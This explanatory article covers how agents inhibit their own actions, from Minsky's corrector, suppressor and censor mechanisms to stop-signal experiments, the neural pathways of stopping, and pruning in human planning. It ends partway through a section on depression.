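# How agents block their own unwanted actions: inhibition and filtering in minds and machines

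## What does it mean for an agent to block one of its own actions?

An agent blocks one of its own actions when one part of it stops something the rest has started, chosen, or would otherwise have considered doing. Psychologists call this inhibition and study it in people. Engineers build it into robots and software, often as a separate component that checks the main controller's choices or narrows them in advance. Marvin Minsky (1927–2016), a founder of artificial intelligence research at MIT, named the mechanisms according to how early they act. A corrector stops an action after it has begun. A suppressor vetoes an action the agent has chosen or is considering, before it begins. A censor acts earlier, on the states or thoughts that usually precede the unwanted action, so that the agent never considers it.

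### The agent loop

In psychology, robotics and AI, an agent is anything that takes in information about its situation and acts on it, such as a person, a rat, a warehouse robot or a program that buys plane tickets. We can describe its activity as a loop. The agent perceives its situation, generates options, evaluates them, chooses one and acts, which changes the situation and starts the loop again. Real agents don't always follow these steps exactly. A reflex skips the middle three, and people often evaluate a first option before they have a second. But the loop helps us identify the step at which an agent blocks an action.

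A state is the condition of things at one moment, either in the world (the candle is lit, the hand is ten centimetres away) or in the mind (the person is thinking about the salt behind the candle). An action is anything the agent does that changes the state. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. It need not be written down, and a habit counts. A goal is a state that the agent represents and works towards. *Glossary and Bibliography*, the closing part of Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* (1986), links goals to a process that compares the present state with the wanted one and acts to make them more alike.

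Suppose that in state *s* the agent generates a set of options *O*(*s*), gives each option *a* a value *V*(*s*, *a*), and carries out the one with the highest value. A filter is any component that removes or replaces some of the options the agent would otherwise consider or carry out. A filter can steer the agent away from *s* or keep *a* out of *O*(*s*). It can also let *a* into the set and then keep it from reaching the muscles or motors, even if *a* has the highest value. Once the movement has started, a filter can still stop it partway.

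Minsky used the word "agent" for any component of a mental process that is simple enough to understand, and he pictured a mind as a large society of such components (Singh, 2003, *Examining the Society of Mind*). A censor is therefore an agent in his books. More commonly, "agent" means the whole person or machine, and the censor is one of its parts.

### A hand and a flame

Minsky (2005) used the example of a hand and a flame to explain all three mechanisms in *From Pain to Suffering*, a draft chapter of his later book *The Emotion Machine*. In a more detailed version of this example, someone at dinner wants the salt, which is behind a lit candle.

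If the diner has only a corrector, the hand starts on a path through the flame, and the corrector detects mid-movement that it is heading for a burn. The arm then stops or jerks back, but the warning may come too late to prevent the burn.

With a suppressor, the diner thinks of reaching straight across for the salt and may decide to do it, but the suppressor blocks the action before the arm moves, so nobody gets burned. The diner loses a moment because the suppressor doesn't supply an alternative, and the hand stays where it is until the diner thinks of another way to get the salt.

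A censor prevents even the idea of an unwanted action. Seeing salt behind a candle is a precursor, meaning a state from which an unwanted action or outcome tends to follow. The censor recognises the precursor and steers the diner's thinking towards going round the candle or asking a neighbour. Minsky held that this wastes no time at all. He suggested that some experts work so fast partly because wrong moves never occur to them, so they don't have to stop and reject them.

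People often confuse suppressors with correctors, partly because the everyday phrase "stopping yourself" covers both. Minsky explicitly states in *Censors*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, that a suppressor acts just before an action is performed. His corrector acts after the action has started. Singh's summary describes suppressors as suppressing dangerous "actions themselves", which could mean either. The timing matters because a suppressor acts before the action has changed anything, while a corrector may act after harm has begun, such as when the diner's sleeve has already caught fire.

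*Suppressors*, the preceding section of the book, proposes a part of the mind that recognises a state in the chain of mental states that led to a past mistake, and intervenes. The part is a suppressor if it waits for the bad idea itself, and a censor if it reacts to the states that lead up to the idea. MIT Media Lab's *Society of Mind* (2015), a set of course slides, reproduces Minsky's mottoes for the two, "Stop thinking that!" for the suppressor and "Don't even begin to think that!" for the censor.

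The censor's motto sounds like a paradox, because telling someone not to think of a monkey makes them think of one. In Minsky's 2005 draft, a student asks how a censor could ward off a thought unless it already knew what the person was about to think. Minsky replies that the censor can use a record of which choices led to mistakes, without needing a copy of the thought. When a similar choice comes up, it steers the agent towards the other option. The student then asks what happens if both options are equally bad. In that case the censor has to act before the agent gets into the bad position, so it must record several of the steps that led there. Minsky recognised that this can take a great deal of memory.

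### How the terms changed

The idea is older than the three names. According to Singh, an unpublished book draft that Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert had written by 1976 already described parts of the mind that work by "censoring" others. The word came from Sigmund Freud, who imagined a doorkeeper between an anteroom full of unconscious impulses and the room where consciousness sits. Freud thought it made little difference whether the doorkeeper turned an impulse away at the threshold or threw it out after it had entered, but the distinction mattered a lot to Minsky because he cared about the time a mind spends on backtracking.

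In *Jokes and the Logic of the Cognitive Unconscious*, a 1980 MIT memo, Minsky distinguished two mechanisms, both of which he called censors at that point. Type (i) suppresses an idea already in the mind, while type (ii) keeps the idea from arising. A type (i) censor is easy to start building because it only has to wait for the bad event, but it does nothing to stop the event from recurring. A type (ii) censor is harder to build because it has to recognise precursors, which requires a short-term memory of what just happened and a long-term memory for what it has learned. Its job at the moment of action is easier, though, because a precursor usually leads to several options and suppressing one leaves the others available. In Minsky's example, a type (ii) censor recognises a familiar joke from the set-up, while with a type (i) censor one has to listen until the punch line.

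By 1986 type (i) had become the suppressor, and "censor" meant type (ii) only. The corrector arrived with the *Emotion Machine* draft.

| When the mechanism acts | Memo of 1980 | *The Society of Mind* (1986) | Draft of 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the action has begun | no name | no name | corrector |
| After the idea, before the action | type (i) censor | suppressor | suppressor |
| Before the idea | type (ii) censor | censor | censor |

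The entries in the middle row match closely but not perfectly. The memo is about stopping thoughts, while the 1986 book is mostly about stopping the actions that would follow from them. The book's glossary returns to the older meaning, though, describing a suppressor as something that disrupts a mental state.

The draft also grouped all three as "Critics", parts of the mind that each learn to recognise one kind of mistake. A later chapter of the same draft, *Thinking* (Minsky, 2005), broadened the term further, so that a Critic recognises a type of problem and switches on a different way of thinking about it, such as reasoning by analogy or breaking the problem into parts. Blocking is then one possible response among several, and stopping a bad thought becomes harder to distinguish from starting a better one.

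### Watching without understanding

All of this requires one part of a mind to observe another. Minsky suggested this could work in a brain with two parts. The A-brain is connected to the world, where it perceives and acts on things like candles and salt. The B-brain is connected only to the A-brain. It takes its inputs from inside A and sends its outputs back there, so it perceives and acts only on what A is doing.

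B can intervene in A's activity without knowing what A's states mean. Minsky (1994) gives examples in *Negative Expertise*. If A seems to be repeating itself, B could make it stop and try something else. If A gets lost in detail, B could make it take a higher-level view. If A asks more than three "whys" in a row, B could hand control to another part. Minsky compares B to a management consultant who can judge how a client works without knowing the client's trade.

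The flame is a harder case than the loop, because a part that observes only A can't recognize a flame. It could still learn that one pattern of activity in A has tended to come shortly before another that goes with pain, and disturb A when the earlier pattern appears. That is a type (ii) censor, and Minsky supposed that such censors could act so quickly and gently that the person would notice nothing. The method is rather crude, since the 1980 memo has B simply disturb A enough to suppress the unwanted activity. Minsky remarks that it would be better for B to remember a good alternative, but he leaves that aside.

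Because B doesn't know what A's actions mean, it can make a false block, which is the blocking of an action that would have been harmless. *B-Brains*, an earlier section of *The Society of Mind*, gives the example of a person adding up a long column of numbers. To B, this looks just like being stuck in a loop, so B interferes, and the person finds it hard to concentrate and complains of boredom. Minsky also warned that the whole system might become unstable if A and B watch each other too closely.

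### Negative expertise

Minsky called the knowledge stored in all these mechanisms negative expertise, or knowing what not to do. The expert systems of his day were programs that encoded a specialist's knowledge, almost entirely as rules of the form "if X happens, do Y". He thought this missed much of what experts know. People stay alive partly by knowing rules such as "if you are close to a precipice, don't walk toward it", and he believed that much of thinking depends on similar rules about which lines of thought to avoid.

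Blocked actions are hard to detect. A psychologist who watches behaviour sees what people do, not the actions that a censor successfully blocked. Asking people doesn't help much either, because they don't experience the thoughts that were blocked. This is a practical problem for anyone who interviews experts to build their knowledge into a program, a point that Minsky credits to Neil Agnew. Outsiders can sometimes notice indirect signs, such as a topic that someone keeps avoiding or forgetting, or a habit of citing only the cases that went well.

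Minsky also suspected that negative knowledge makes up a large part of what people know, but he had no measurements to support this. He argued that psychologists neglected censors because censors are invisible, but evidence would also be scarce if there were few censors. The closest thing to a test is in his memo on jokes. If people laugh when they build a new censor, jokes should become less funny with repetition, and most do. Jokes about sex, however, stay funny for a long time. Minsky replied that the censors for that subject may learn slowly, which is possible but makes the theory harder to refute.

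Another way to test the theory would be to implement it on a computer, which Minsky preferred to experiments on people. But in the glossary of his 1986 book, he conceded that nobody had simulated the book's theories, partly because he had not specified them clearly enough. Singh found 17 years later that there had been few attempts to implement much of the theory. Corrector, suppressor and censor are best treated as categories for sorting mechanisms, and we would need separate evidence to establish whether people have censors and how many.

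### Low value, competition and punishment

Several other things can keep a hand out of a flame, and from outside they look the same.

An agent may avoid an action by giving it a low value instead of blocking it. In the notation above, *a* stays in *O*(*s*), the agent spends some effort evaluating it, and *V*(*s*, *a*) comes out low. The action can then come back whenever the payoffs change. If someone drops a wedding ring into a fire, for example, reaching in may suddenly have a higher value than any other action. A blocked action doesn't come back merely because its value has risen. Engineers make the same distinction between a penalty and a constraint.

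Blocks are not absolute, though. Minsky says people must sometimes suppress their own suppressors, and he retells the story of G. Gordon Liddy, the Watergate conspirator, who burned his arm with cigarettes, matches and candles until he could hold his hand in a flame at will. The training may have weakened a block, or it may only have made pain count for less. The story fits both explanations. To tell them apart, we would need to know whether a large enough reward could have got him to hold his hand in the flame without any training.

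An action can also lose a competition with another action. Minsky describes groups of mental parts wired so that each inhibits all the others, which leaves only one active at a time. If the telephone rings and the diner reaches for it instead of the salt, nothing in the diner was directed against reaching for the salt. The difference can show when there is no good alternative. A competition always has a winner, so the agent still does something, whereas a suppressor may leave the agent doing nothing until it has a new idea.

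Blocking and competition can overlap, because an agent can block an action by setting up a competitor to it. Minsky describes nodding off while working on a technical problem, then imagining that a rival was about to solve it. The flash of anger kept him awake. Anger outcompeted sleep, and whether that also counts as blocking depends on what triggered the anger. If the onset of sleep triggered it, as Minsky thought, then some part of him was using anger to suppress sleep.

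Punishment comes too late to stop an act, but it can change what the agent does next time, either by lowering the value of the action or by causing the agent to build a block. Minsky strongly preferred the second. A child who wants a sibling's toy will first try grabbing it, and the parents will put a stop to that. But if the child learned never to take what it wants, it would become helpless. Minsky thought it better to keep the general method and add a censor that blocks it only where it fails. He had the same worry about "breaking connections" after a mistake, because other behaviour may depend on those connections and the agent would lose the chance to find out what went wrong.

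When people leave a room by the door, they usually don't consider other exits. As Minsky puts it, "you don't even think of jumping out the window". Punishment is an unlikely explanation, because most people have never tried jumping. The low-value account implies that a person considers the window each time and rejects it, and the competition account implies that the idea of the window arises but loses to the idea of the door. Neither fits the experience of leaving a room, though Minsky's doubts about introspection make that experience weak evidence. People in a burning building do think of the window, as the low-value account predicts, but they would also do so if a censor suppressed the idea only in ordinary rooms.

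Minsky's own account of the case differs a little from all of these. He contrasts a mind that generates options and then tests them with one that has learned from past failures not to generate the bad options at all. Waiting to inhibit them at the moment of choice would take longer. On this account, no act of blocking can be observed in the person who walks to the door. The earlier learning still counts as a filter if the window would have come to mind without it. A visitor who hasn't noticed the window also leaves by the door, but without filtering anything out.

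## How do people stop a movement they have already begun?

People stop a movement by starting a second process that suppresses it. In healthy young adults, stopping takes about a fifth of a second, and a movement that is too far along by then goes ahead anyway. Psychologists know this mainly from the stop-signal task, a laboratory exercise that lets them estimate how long stopping takes even though a successful stop produces no response to time.

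### The stop-signal task

A participant presses a left or right key as fast as possible to match the direction of an arrow on a screen. On some trials, a stop signal, such as a cross replacing the arrow, appears after a short delay, and the participant has to try not to press. Most people manage this easily when the delay is very short but nearly always fail when it is long.

*A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) recommends showing the stop signal on a quarter of trials, because people start waiting for the signal if they expect it more often than that. The computer usually adjusts the delay between the go signal and the stop signal during the session, adding 50 milliseconds (ms) after each successful stop and subtracting 50 ms after each failure. Good and bad stoppers therefore both end up failing about half the time, but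 at different delays.

In a related exercise, the go/no-go task, participants see a single signal that means either "press" or "don't press". *Has stopping stopped making sense?* (Weber, Kemp and Hinder, 2026) describes this as a test of restraint, since the participant may never start to respond. In the stop-signal task, every trial begins with an instruction to press, so participants told to stop usually have to cancel a response already under way.

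### A race between going and stopping

Gordon Logan and William Cowan (1984), in *On the Ability to Inhibit Thought and Action*, worked out how to estimate the time it takes to stop an action, which can't be observed directly. In their independent race model, the arrow starts a go process and the stop signal starts a stop process. The two run in parallel, and the participant presses the key only if the go process finishes first.

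Let *G* be the time the go process takes on a given trial, *d* the delay before the stop signal, and *S* the time the stop process takes, known as the stop-signal reaction time. In the simplest version *S* is the same on every trial. The stop process then finishes at *d* + *S*, counting from the arrow, and the participant fails to stop whenever the go process gets there first:

*P*(failing to stop at delay *d*) = *P*(*G* < *d* + *S*)

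The chance of failing to stop is therefore the share of go times shorter than the delay plus the stop-signal reaction time, *S*. We can measure go times on the ordinary trials and count the failures, so *S* is the only unknown.

Suppose a participant's median go time is 500 ms, and half of all stops fail when the stop signal comes 280 ms after the go signal. The stop process must then finish at 500 ms, because half the go times are shorter than that. It started at 280 ms, so stopping takes about 220 ms.

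Suppose the delay before the stop signal is 380 ms. The participant still takes 220 ms to stop, so the stop process finishes at 600 ms, too late to block any response that would have taken less time than that. If the go times follow a bell curve with a mean of 500 ms and a standard deviation of 100 ms, the participant fails to stop 84% of responses. With a delay of 180 ms, the cut-off would be 400 ms and the participant would fail to stop only 16%.

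The model also predicts that responses made despite the stop signal are faster than average, because the stop process blocks the slower ones. With the same bell curve, failed stops at the 280 ms delay would have an average response time of about 420 ms, compared with 500 ms for ordinary responses.

*Global Motor System Suppression as the Primary Mechanism of Human Action Stopping* (Ray Chaudhuri, Long and Hannah, 2025) reanalyses an experiment in which 17 people took 430 ms on average to press a key and 391 ms when they failed to stop. The average delay before the stop signal was 194 ms. Subtracting this from the average go time gives 236 ms, but the published estimate of the stop-signal reaction time is 217 ms. The simple subtraction is popular, but a few very slow responses can distort it. Verbruggen and colleagues prefer to rank the go times. If someone fails on 45% of stop trials and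 has 200 go trials, they subtract the average delay from the 90th fastest go time.

### When going and stopping are not independent

The calculation uses go times from ordinary trials to infer what happened on stop trials, so it can be wrong if the go and stop processes affect each other. Colonius, Jahansa and colleagues (2023) separate two assumptions in *Towards Dependent Race Models for the Stop-Signal Paradigm*. Context independence means that go times have the same distribution whether or not a stop signal appears. Stochastic independence means that, on a stop trial, knowing how long the go process takes doesn't help predict how long the stop process takes.

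Researchers can test the model by comparing the speed of failed stops with that of ordinary responses. If the failed stops are slower, something is wrong with the model. In 2021, Patrick Bissett and colleagues surveyed 14 experiments and found serious violations of this kind, mostly at delays under 200 ms. They concluded that context independence fails. This is plausible at short delays, because a stop signal that appears almost immediately after the arrow could interfere with seeing it.

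Colonius and colleagues show that a failure of stochastic independence could produce the same pattern. Imagine that lapses of attention slow both processes but slow stopping more. Stops would then fail mostly on trials where the go process was also slow, and the failures could come out slower than average even though the stop signal had no effect on the go process. To allow for such links, they use copulas, which are functions that join two separate distributions into one joint distribution. One of their examples is

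*H*(*s*, *t*) = *F*(*s*) *K*(*t*) [1 + δ(1 − *F*(*s*))(1 − *K*(*t*))]

Here *F*(*s*) is the probability that going takes at most *s*, *K*(*t*) is the probability that stopping takes at most *t*, and *H*(*s*, *t*) is the probability of both. The number δ lies between −1 and 1, and setting it to zero gives the independent race. However, the data do not determine which copula to use, and the paper offers a proof of concept but no tested way of fitting such models.

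Another puzzle is how a brain could run two independent processes when the cells for going and stopping clearly influence each other. Leanne Boucher and colleagues proposed an answer in 2007, in *Inhibitory Control in Mind and Brain*. In their interactive race model, the stop process spends most of its time getting started, then suppresses the go process quickly and strongly. Because the two barely interact until the end, the independent model's predictions are nearly right.

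If a participant doesn't notice the stop signal, the stop process never starts, and the standard calculation counts this as slow stopping. Newer statistical methods estimate the whole distribution of stopping times, and some also estimate how often the stop process fails to start. Weber and colleagues describe a study in which children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder had a typical stopping speed no slower than that of other children but had more very slow stops, which points to lapses of attention.

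Researchers can also measure stopping without the race model by recording muscle activity. On many successful stops, the muscle that would press the key begins to contract, but its activity ends before the key goes down. The time from the stop signal until this activity starts to fall, typically about 160 ms in healthy young adults, measures how quickly the person stopped on that trial. These recordings also show that a stop that appears to prevent a movement can interrupt one that has already begun in the muscle.

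Muscle recordings miss the trials on which the muscle never becomes active, and it isn't clear how much this biases the results. According to Weber and colleagues, both the muscle measure and the stop-signal reaction time vary a good deal between sessions for the same person. Both are more reliable for comparing conditions within a session than for ranking people by how well they stop.

### The point of no return

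If stopping takes 220 ms, a stop signal that comes less than 220 ms before the key press is too late. The race model therefore implies a point of no return, after which no veto can stop the key press.

In *The Point of No Return in Vetoing Self-Initiated Movements* (2016), Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues looked for the point after which people can no longer stop a movement that they start whenever they like. During the last second or so before such a movement, electrodes on the scalp pick up a gradual change in voltage called the readiness potential. The researchers trained a brain-computer interface, a program that reads brain signals as they occur, to detect each participant's readiness potential. Participants then played a game in which they earned points by pressing a button whenever they chose, while the interface tried to predict the movement and give a stop signal first.

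People could still cancel a movement after the readiness potential had begun if the stop signal came more than about 200 ms before the movement started. If it came later, they began to move anyway. This limit is close to ordinary stop-signal reaction times, as we would expect if the same race between going and stopping determines the outcome in both cases.

The experiment bears on an older argument about free will. In the 1980s the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet found that the readiness potential starts several hundred milliseconds before people report deciding to move. He suggested that the conscious mind could still veto the movement before it began. Schultze-Kraft's result supports part of this idea by showing that the readiness potential doesn't commit a person to moving.

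The experiment doesn't show that the veto is conscious, because the participants stopped in response to a signal, and a brain can begin responding to a signal before the person is aware of it. The 200 ms limit also includes the time needed to see the signal, so it may not apply to a change of mind that comes from within. If it did, there would be little time for the conscious veto Libet proposed, as his participants reported deciding only about 200 ms before they moved.

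*The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues, 2016), a review that Schultze-Kraft co-wrote, describes a detector that other researchers in Berlin built to pick up a driver's intention to brake in an emergency. In a simulator it gained about 130 ms, which at 100 km/h shortens the stopping distance by more than three and a half metres. But the review points out that a car that brakes as soon as it detects the intention takes away the driver's chance to cancel it, for example on realising that steering around the obstacle would be better.

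### How the brain applies the brakes

The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, help control which movements go ahead. At rest, their output inhibits the thalamus, which would otherwise excite the motor cortex. This holds movements back by default. When a person acts, signals along the direct pathway lift this inhibition for the chosen action.

To stop the action, the brain has to restore the inhibition, which it can do through two main pathways. The indirect pathway probably begins in the pre-supplementary motor area, near the midline of the frontal lobe, and passes through several parts of the basal ganglia. The hyperdirect pathway is faster because it runs straight from the cortex to the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that increases the inhibitory output. Many researchers think the stopping signal in the hyperdirect pathway comes from the right inferior frontal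 gyrus, on the side of the frontal lobe.

Restoring inhibition affects more than the movement that has to stop. Researchers can test how ready a muscle is to move by applying a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex and measuring the twitch that follows. Shortly after a stop signal, the twitches shrink even in muscles the task doesn't involve, such as the leg muscles when someone stops a hand movement. Researchers broadly agree that this global suppression happens but disagree about whether it is enough to stop a movement.

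### Does stopping take one stage or two?

Robert Schmidt and Joshua Berke proposed in 2017 that stopping has two stages, "pause" and "cancel". In the version that others later developed for people, any striking event, even one that doesn't call for stopping, sets off a rapid pause through the hyperdirect pathway, which briefly holds back all movement. The slower indirect pathway then cancels the particular movement to be stopped. The idea came from recordings in rodents, whose subthalamic nucleus becomes active about 15 ms after a stop cue, long before the animal stops. In humans and monkeys, this activity typically begins around 130 to 170 ms after the cue.

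Good evidence supports the pause stage. An unexpected event can suppress muscles across the body, even in a task that never requires stopping. Evidence for a separate cancel stage is harder to obtain because researchers have to find an effect specific to the movement being stopped, in addition to the general suppression.

In *Examining motor evidence for the pause-then-cancel model of action-stopping*, Tatz, Carlson and colleagues (2024) tested whether people stop an action by pausing it and then cancelling it in a separate stage. Participants alternated between pressing keys and saying letters aloud, with stop signals in both tasks. The researchers tested a forearm muscle that was needed for pressing keys but not for speaking, so a cancel stage should affect it only in the key-pressing task. They found that when participants stopped a key press, the muscle needed extra suppression to counteract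 the rising drive to press, especially at the later times tested. They took this as evidence of a second process. However, a single process that cut off the drive to press could also keep the muscle's readiness from rising.

They also measured the silent period, a short gap in muscle activity after each magnetic pulse. It was longer on stop trials, and the increase was larger at later times, as would be expected if there were a cancel stage. But they analysed it only in the key-pressing task, so we can't tell from this result whether the effect was specific to the muscle being stopped.

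Ray Chaudhuri and colleagues argue from the timing of muscle activity that stopping has a single stage. In the key-pressing data, the muscle had begun to contract on 70% of successful stops. Its activity started to fall 155 ms after the stop signal and ended at 201 ms, slightly before the stop-signal reaction time of 217 ms. Allowing for the time a command takes to travel from the brain to the hand, they estimate that the motor cortex stopped driving the muscle at about 177 ms, when global suppression was still present. The brain wave that some researchers regard as the sign of cancelling appears around the stop-signal reaction time, when the muscle had usually already stopped.

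A key press is over almost as soon as it starts, so a second experiment had 20 people move a computer mouse about 10 cm towards a target. They sometimes stopped before the cursor left its starting square, and otherwise nearly always stopped before it reached the target. In both cases, the muscle driving the arm became inactive well before the estimated stopping time. If the arm was already moving, global suppression faded by about 200 ms, just as the opposing muscle became active to brake the arm. If the arm hadn't moved, the suppression lasted until at least 300 ms. Stopping a reach therefore involves several steps, and on this account only one of them suppresses the original command.

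Timing alone doesn't prove that global suppression silenced the muscle. In the key-pressing experiment, activity outlasted the estimated stopping time on about a third of successful stops, although this could partly be because the researchers had to compare each trial with a single average stopping time. In the reaching task, the driving muscle also became active again after the first burst. The researchers interpret this as an effort to hold the arm in place, since it also happened on ordinary reaches, and they can't exclude a contribution from other parts of the basal ganglia.

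In their review, Weber and colleagues raise the same difficulty for the two-stage model. If the pause can end a movement by itself, it isn't clear what the cancel stage adds. They also question the use of "ignore" signals, which look much like stop signals but mean that the participant should carry on. Researchers use them to isolate the pause, but participants may stop at every signal and restart once they recognise which one it was, in which case ignore signals trigger real stopping as well. Supporters of the two-stage model have proposed a "pause-then-retune" version, in which the second stage can revise a movement as well as cancel it.

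The most direct recent evidence for the two-stage view comes from recordings inside the brain. In *A cortico-subthalamic circuit rapidly engages and releases inhibition of specific movements*, Soh, Hervault and colleagues (2026) studied 15 people with Parkinson's disease who had electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus as part of their treatment. They prepared to press two buttons, one with each hand, and then received a signal that meant stop both hands, stop one hand, or ignore the signal and press both.

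All three signals quickly increased bursts of beta activity, a brain rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles per second that accompanies inhibition. The responses diverged only later. When people had to stop completely, the bursts rose above their resting level and stayed there for more than a second. When at least one hand had to continue, the bursts dropped again, which would have allowed the press to go ahead. This fits a general pause followed by a situation-dependent stage. But the recordings came from a single site that both pathways pass through, so they can't show whether each stage has its own pathway.

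The differences also appeared after the stop-signal reaction time, which was 330 ms in these patients, so they came too late to have decided the race between going and stopping. Soh and colleagues speculate that stopping has to "keep winning" for a while to prevent a late response, and they report that some muscle activity remained even after full stops. However, their muscle traces are averages aligned to the signal, and Ray Chaudhuri and colleagues had warned that such averaging can make many sharp endings at different times look like one slow decline. Both teams could still be right about the brain if global suppression stops the movement and the later activity prevents it from restarting. Stopping would then have two stages, but "cancel" would be a misleading name for the second.

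Kemp, Salomoni and colleagues (2026) found mixed evidence in *Cortical Contributions to Attentional Orienting and Response Cancellation in Action Stopping*. They measured blood oxygen near the surface of the brain in 28 people while one of two arrows changed colour. The change meant either that people should stop the hand matching that arrow or that they should ignore the change. The pre-supplementary motor area was more active after stop signals than after ignore signals, as the two-stage account predicts for the source of the cancel stage, but the difference was small compared with the variation between trials. The inferior frontal gyrus showed no significant difference. This fits the idea that it responds to any unexpected signal, but doesn't show that the responses were equal.

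The muscle timings went against the retuning idea. If it were right, the hand that had to continue should have recovered faster from an interrupted muscle burst on ignore trials, where the original plan still applied. Recovery took 257 ms on those trials, compared with 230 ms when the other hand had to stop.

The pre-supplementary motor area was also more active on trials where the muscles showed no interrupted burst. Kemp and colleagues suggest that participants had sometimes prepared to stop before any signal appeared, which kept the response from reaching the muscles. They can't confirm the order of events because they measured blood oxygen, which takes several seconds to reflect a change in brain activity.

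## Do people cut off bad options before they think them through?

People do cut off some options early. When they plan several moves ahead, they often stop considering a sequence of moves once it reaches a large loss, so they miss any rewards that come after it. Psychologists call this pruning, and it is probably the closest thing to a censor that they have measured in people.

Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* that researchers can't observe planning directly, so they mostly infer it by fitting computational models to people's choices. The usual model is a decision tree, in which each branch is an action that leads to a state with further branches. A person who makes *N* decisions with *K* options each has *K*<sup>*N*</sup> possible sequences to consider. Pruning reduces this work by leaving out whole branches.

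### The planning task

In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) had 46 volunteers move between six boxes on a screen using two keys. In each box, each key led to a fixed next box and won or lost a fixed amount. Three of the twelve possible moves carried a large loss of 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the volunteer's group. The other nine won 140 pence, won 20 pence or lost 20 pence.

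The volunteers first practised until they could reach a target box in nine out of ten attempts. In each round of the main task, they started in a random box and had to earn as much as possible in a set number of moves, from two to eight. An eight-move round had 256 possible sequences. In half the rounds, they had to enter their last two to four moves together, without feedback, so they couldn't react to the result of each move.

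The size of the large loss determined how much money pruning would cost. In the 140-pence group, there was always an equally good sequence that avoided the large losses. In the other two groups, the best sequence sometimes went through a large loss to reach the 140-pence reward behind it, and pruning cost the most in the 70-pence group.

Suppose a volunteer in the 70-pence group starts in box 3 with three moves to make. Here are two of the eight possible routes, with payoffs in pence:

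| Route | Payoffs | True total | Total if planning stops at the large loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 → 4 → 2 → 3 | −20, +20, −20 | −20 | −20 |
| 3 → 6 → 1 → 2 | −70, −20, +140 | +50 | −70 |

Someone who plans both routes to the end will choose the second, but someone who stops planning at the large loss compares −70 with −20, chooses the first, and ends up 70 pence worse off.

People don't stop every time, so the model gives them a probability of stopping. Let γ<sub>S</sub> be the chance of stopping after a large loss and γ<sub>G</sub> the chance of stopping after any other move. The model counts everything beyond the stopping point as zero, so the second route is worth, on average,

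−70 − 20(1 − γ<sub>S</sub>) + 140(1 − γ<sub>S</sub>)(1 − γ<sub>G</sub>)

If γ<sub>G</sub> is 0.1, the first route is worth about −18 pence. With γ<sub>S</sub> at 0.6, the second route is worth about −28 pence, so the planner avoids it. With γ<sub>S</sub> at 0.5, the second route is worth −17 pence, so the planner narrowly prefers it.

People in the 70-pence group took the better route in this three-move problem, but they tended to miss it when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem. Huys and colleagues show that fixed stopping rates can make people accept an early loss but avoid a later one, though this depends on the payoffs.

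### Pruning or loss aversion?

People might also avoid these routes because of loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Take a sequence that pays −20, −100 and then +140, for a total of +20. A person who stops thinking ahead at the large loss values the sequence at −120. A person who considers all three payoffs would also value it at −120 if losing 100 felt like losing 240. Both would reject the sequence, so we can't tell from a single choice which of them is pruning.

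Huys and colleagues therefore compared models across many different sequences, with a penalty for each extra parameter. A model in which people always looked ahead to the end predicted 77% of choices. Adding a general chance of stopping improved the fit, and adding a separate chance of stopping after large losses improved it further. A model with loss aversion alone fitted poorly. People weighed the large loss about 1.4 times as heavily as the large gain, but the evidence for pruning remained after the model allowed for this. The fitted chance of stopping was higher after large losses than elsewhere for 40 of the 46 volunteers.

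The best model predicted 91% of choices and also included an attraction to boxes that had paid off in the past. From box 6, moving to box 1 costs 20 pence but makes it possible to win 140 on the next move. With only one move left, it is better to go to box 3 and gain 20, but people still chose box 1 about 40% of the time.

### A reflex or a sensible saving of effort?

Huys and colleagues describe both influences as Pavlovian. A Pavlovian response is a fixed reaction to a sign of reward or punishment, and it persists even when it does harm. Pigeons, for example, keep pecking a light that predicts food even if every peck cancels the food.

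Pavlovian avoidance also affects outward actions. In *Causal role of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex* (Kim, Hur and colleagues, 2023), people learned by trial and error whether to press a key or hold back after each of four pictures. When a picture warned of an electric shock, they did worse if they had to press to avoid it than if they had to hold back. Weak electrical stimulation over the right prefrontal cortex reduced this difference, although the comparison involved only 31 people. Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, describes how the same response could affect planning. If each step through a decision tree is an internal action, expecting something bad could suppress the next step as it suppresses a key press.

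Crockett uses this idea to explain why people have stronger moral objections to dropping a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others than to diverting the trolley onto a track where it will kill him. If the trolley is diverted, a person can prune the branch containing the man's death and still count the five lives saved. If the man is dropped, the five survive because of his death, so pruning it removes them from the calculation too. Crockett proposed this explanation but did not test it with an experiment.

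The main evidence that people pruned by reflex in the planning task is that they did so even when it cost them money. Huys and colleagues found no reliable difference in stopping rates between the three groups, even though the 70-pence group lost the most income by pruning. But each group had only 15 or 16 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

*Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati, 2019) argues that pruning is a sensible way to save effort. The planner in its model has a rough estimate of the value of each unexplored branch, based on past experience, and of how uncertain that value is. It explores a branch further only if it might learn something that would change its choice, and only if the expected benefit is worth the time. A large loss usually makes a branch so unpromising that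 exploring it further isn't worthwhile, so the planner can prune it without a special reflex.

Their simulations reproduce a pattern in the 2012 data that seems to count against a reflex. People avoided the best sequences containing a large loss more often when the loss was bigger. But the original model also reproduces this pattern with a single stopping rate, because a bigger loss makes a route look worse even if the person prunes no more than before.

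The simulated planner did too well on short problems. Two moves allow only four sequences, and it nearly always found the best one. People in the 140-pence group often didn't choose a best sequence that contained a large loss, but they could choose an equally good one that avoided it, so this doesn't support the reflex account much.

A better test of whether people stop at a loss to save effort or by reflex would vary what they remember about the branch that follows it. If they are saving effort, they should look further when the branch's remembered value is high or very uncertain, whereas a reflex would stop them regardless of that value. Sezener and colleagues suggest experiments of this kind.

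### Replications and depression

The 2012 study also found that people with more symptoms of depression pruned more after large losses, although all the volunteers were healthy and their symptoms were mild. This seemed to fit an earlier theory by Peter Dayan and Quentin Huys, in which the brain chemical serotonin helps inhibit trains of thought that lead to bad outcomes. The theory predicts that people at risk of depression rely heavily on this inhibition and that it weakens when they become depressed. They would then think through more bad outcomes and see the world more negatively.

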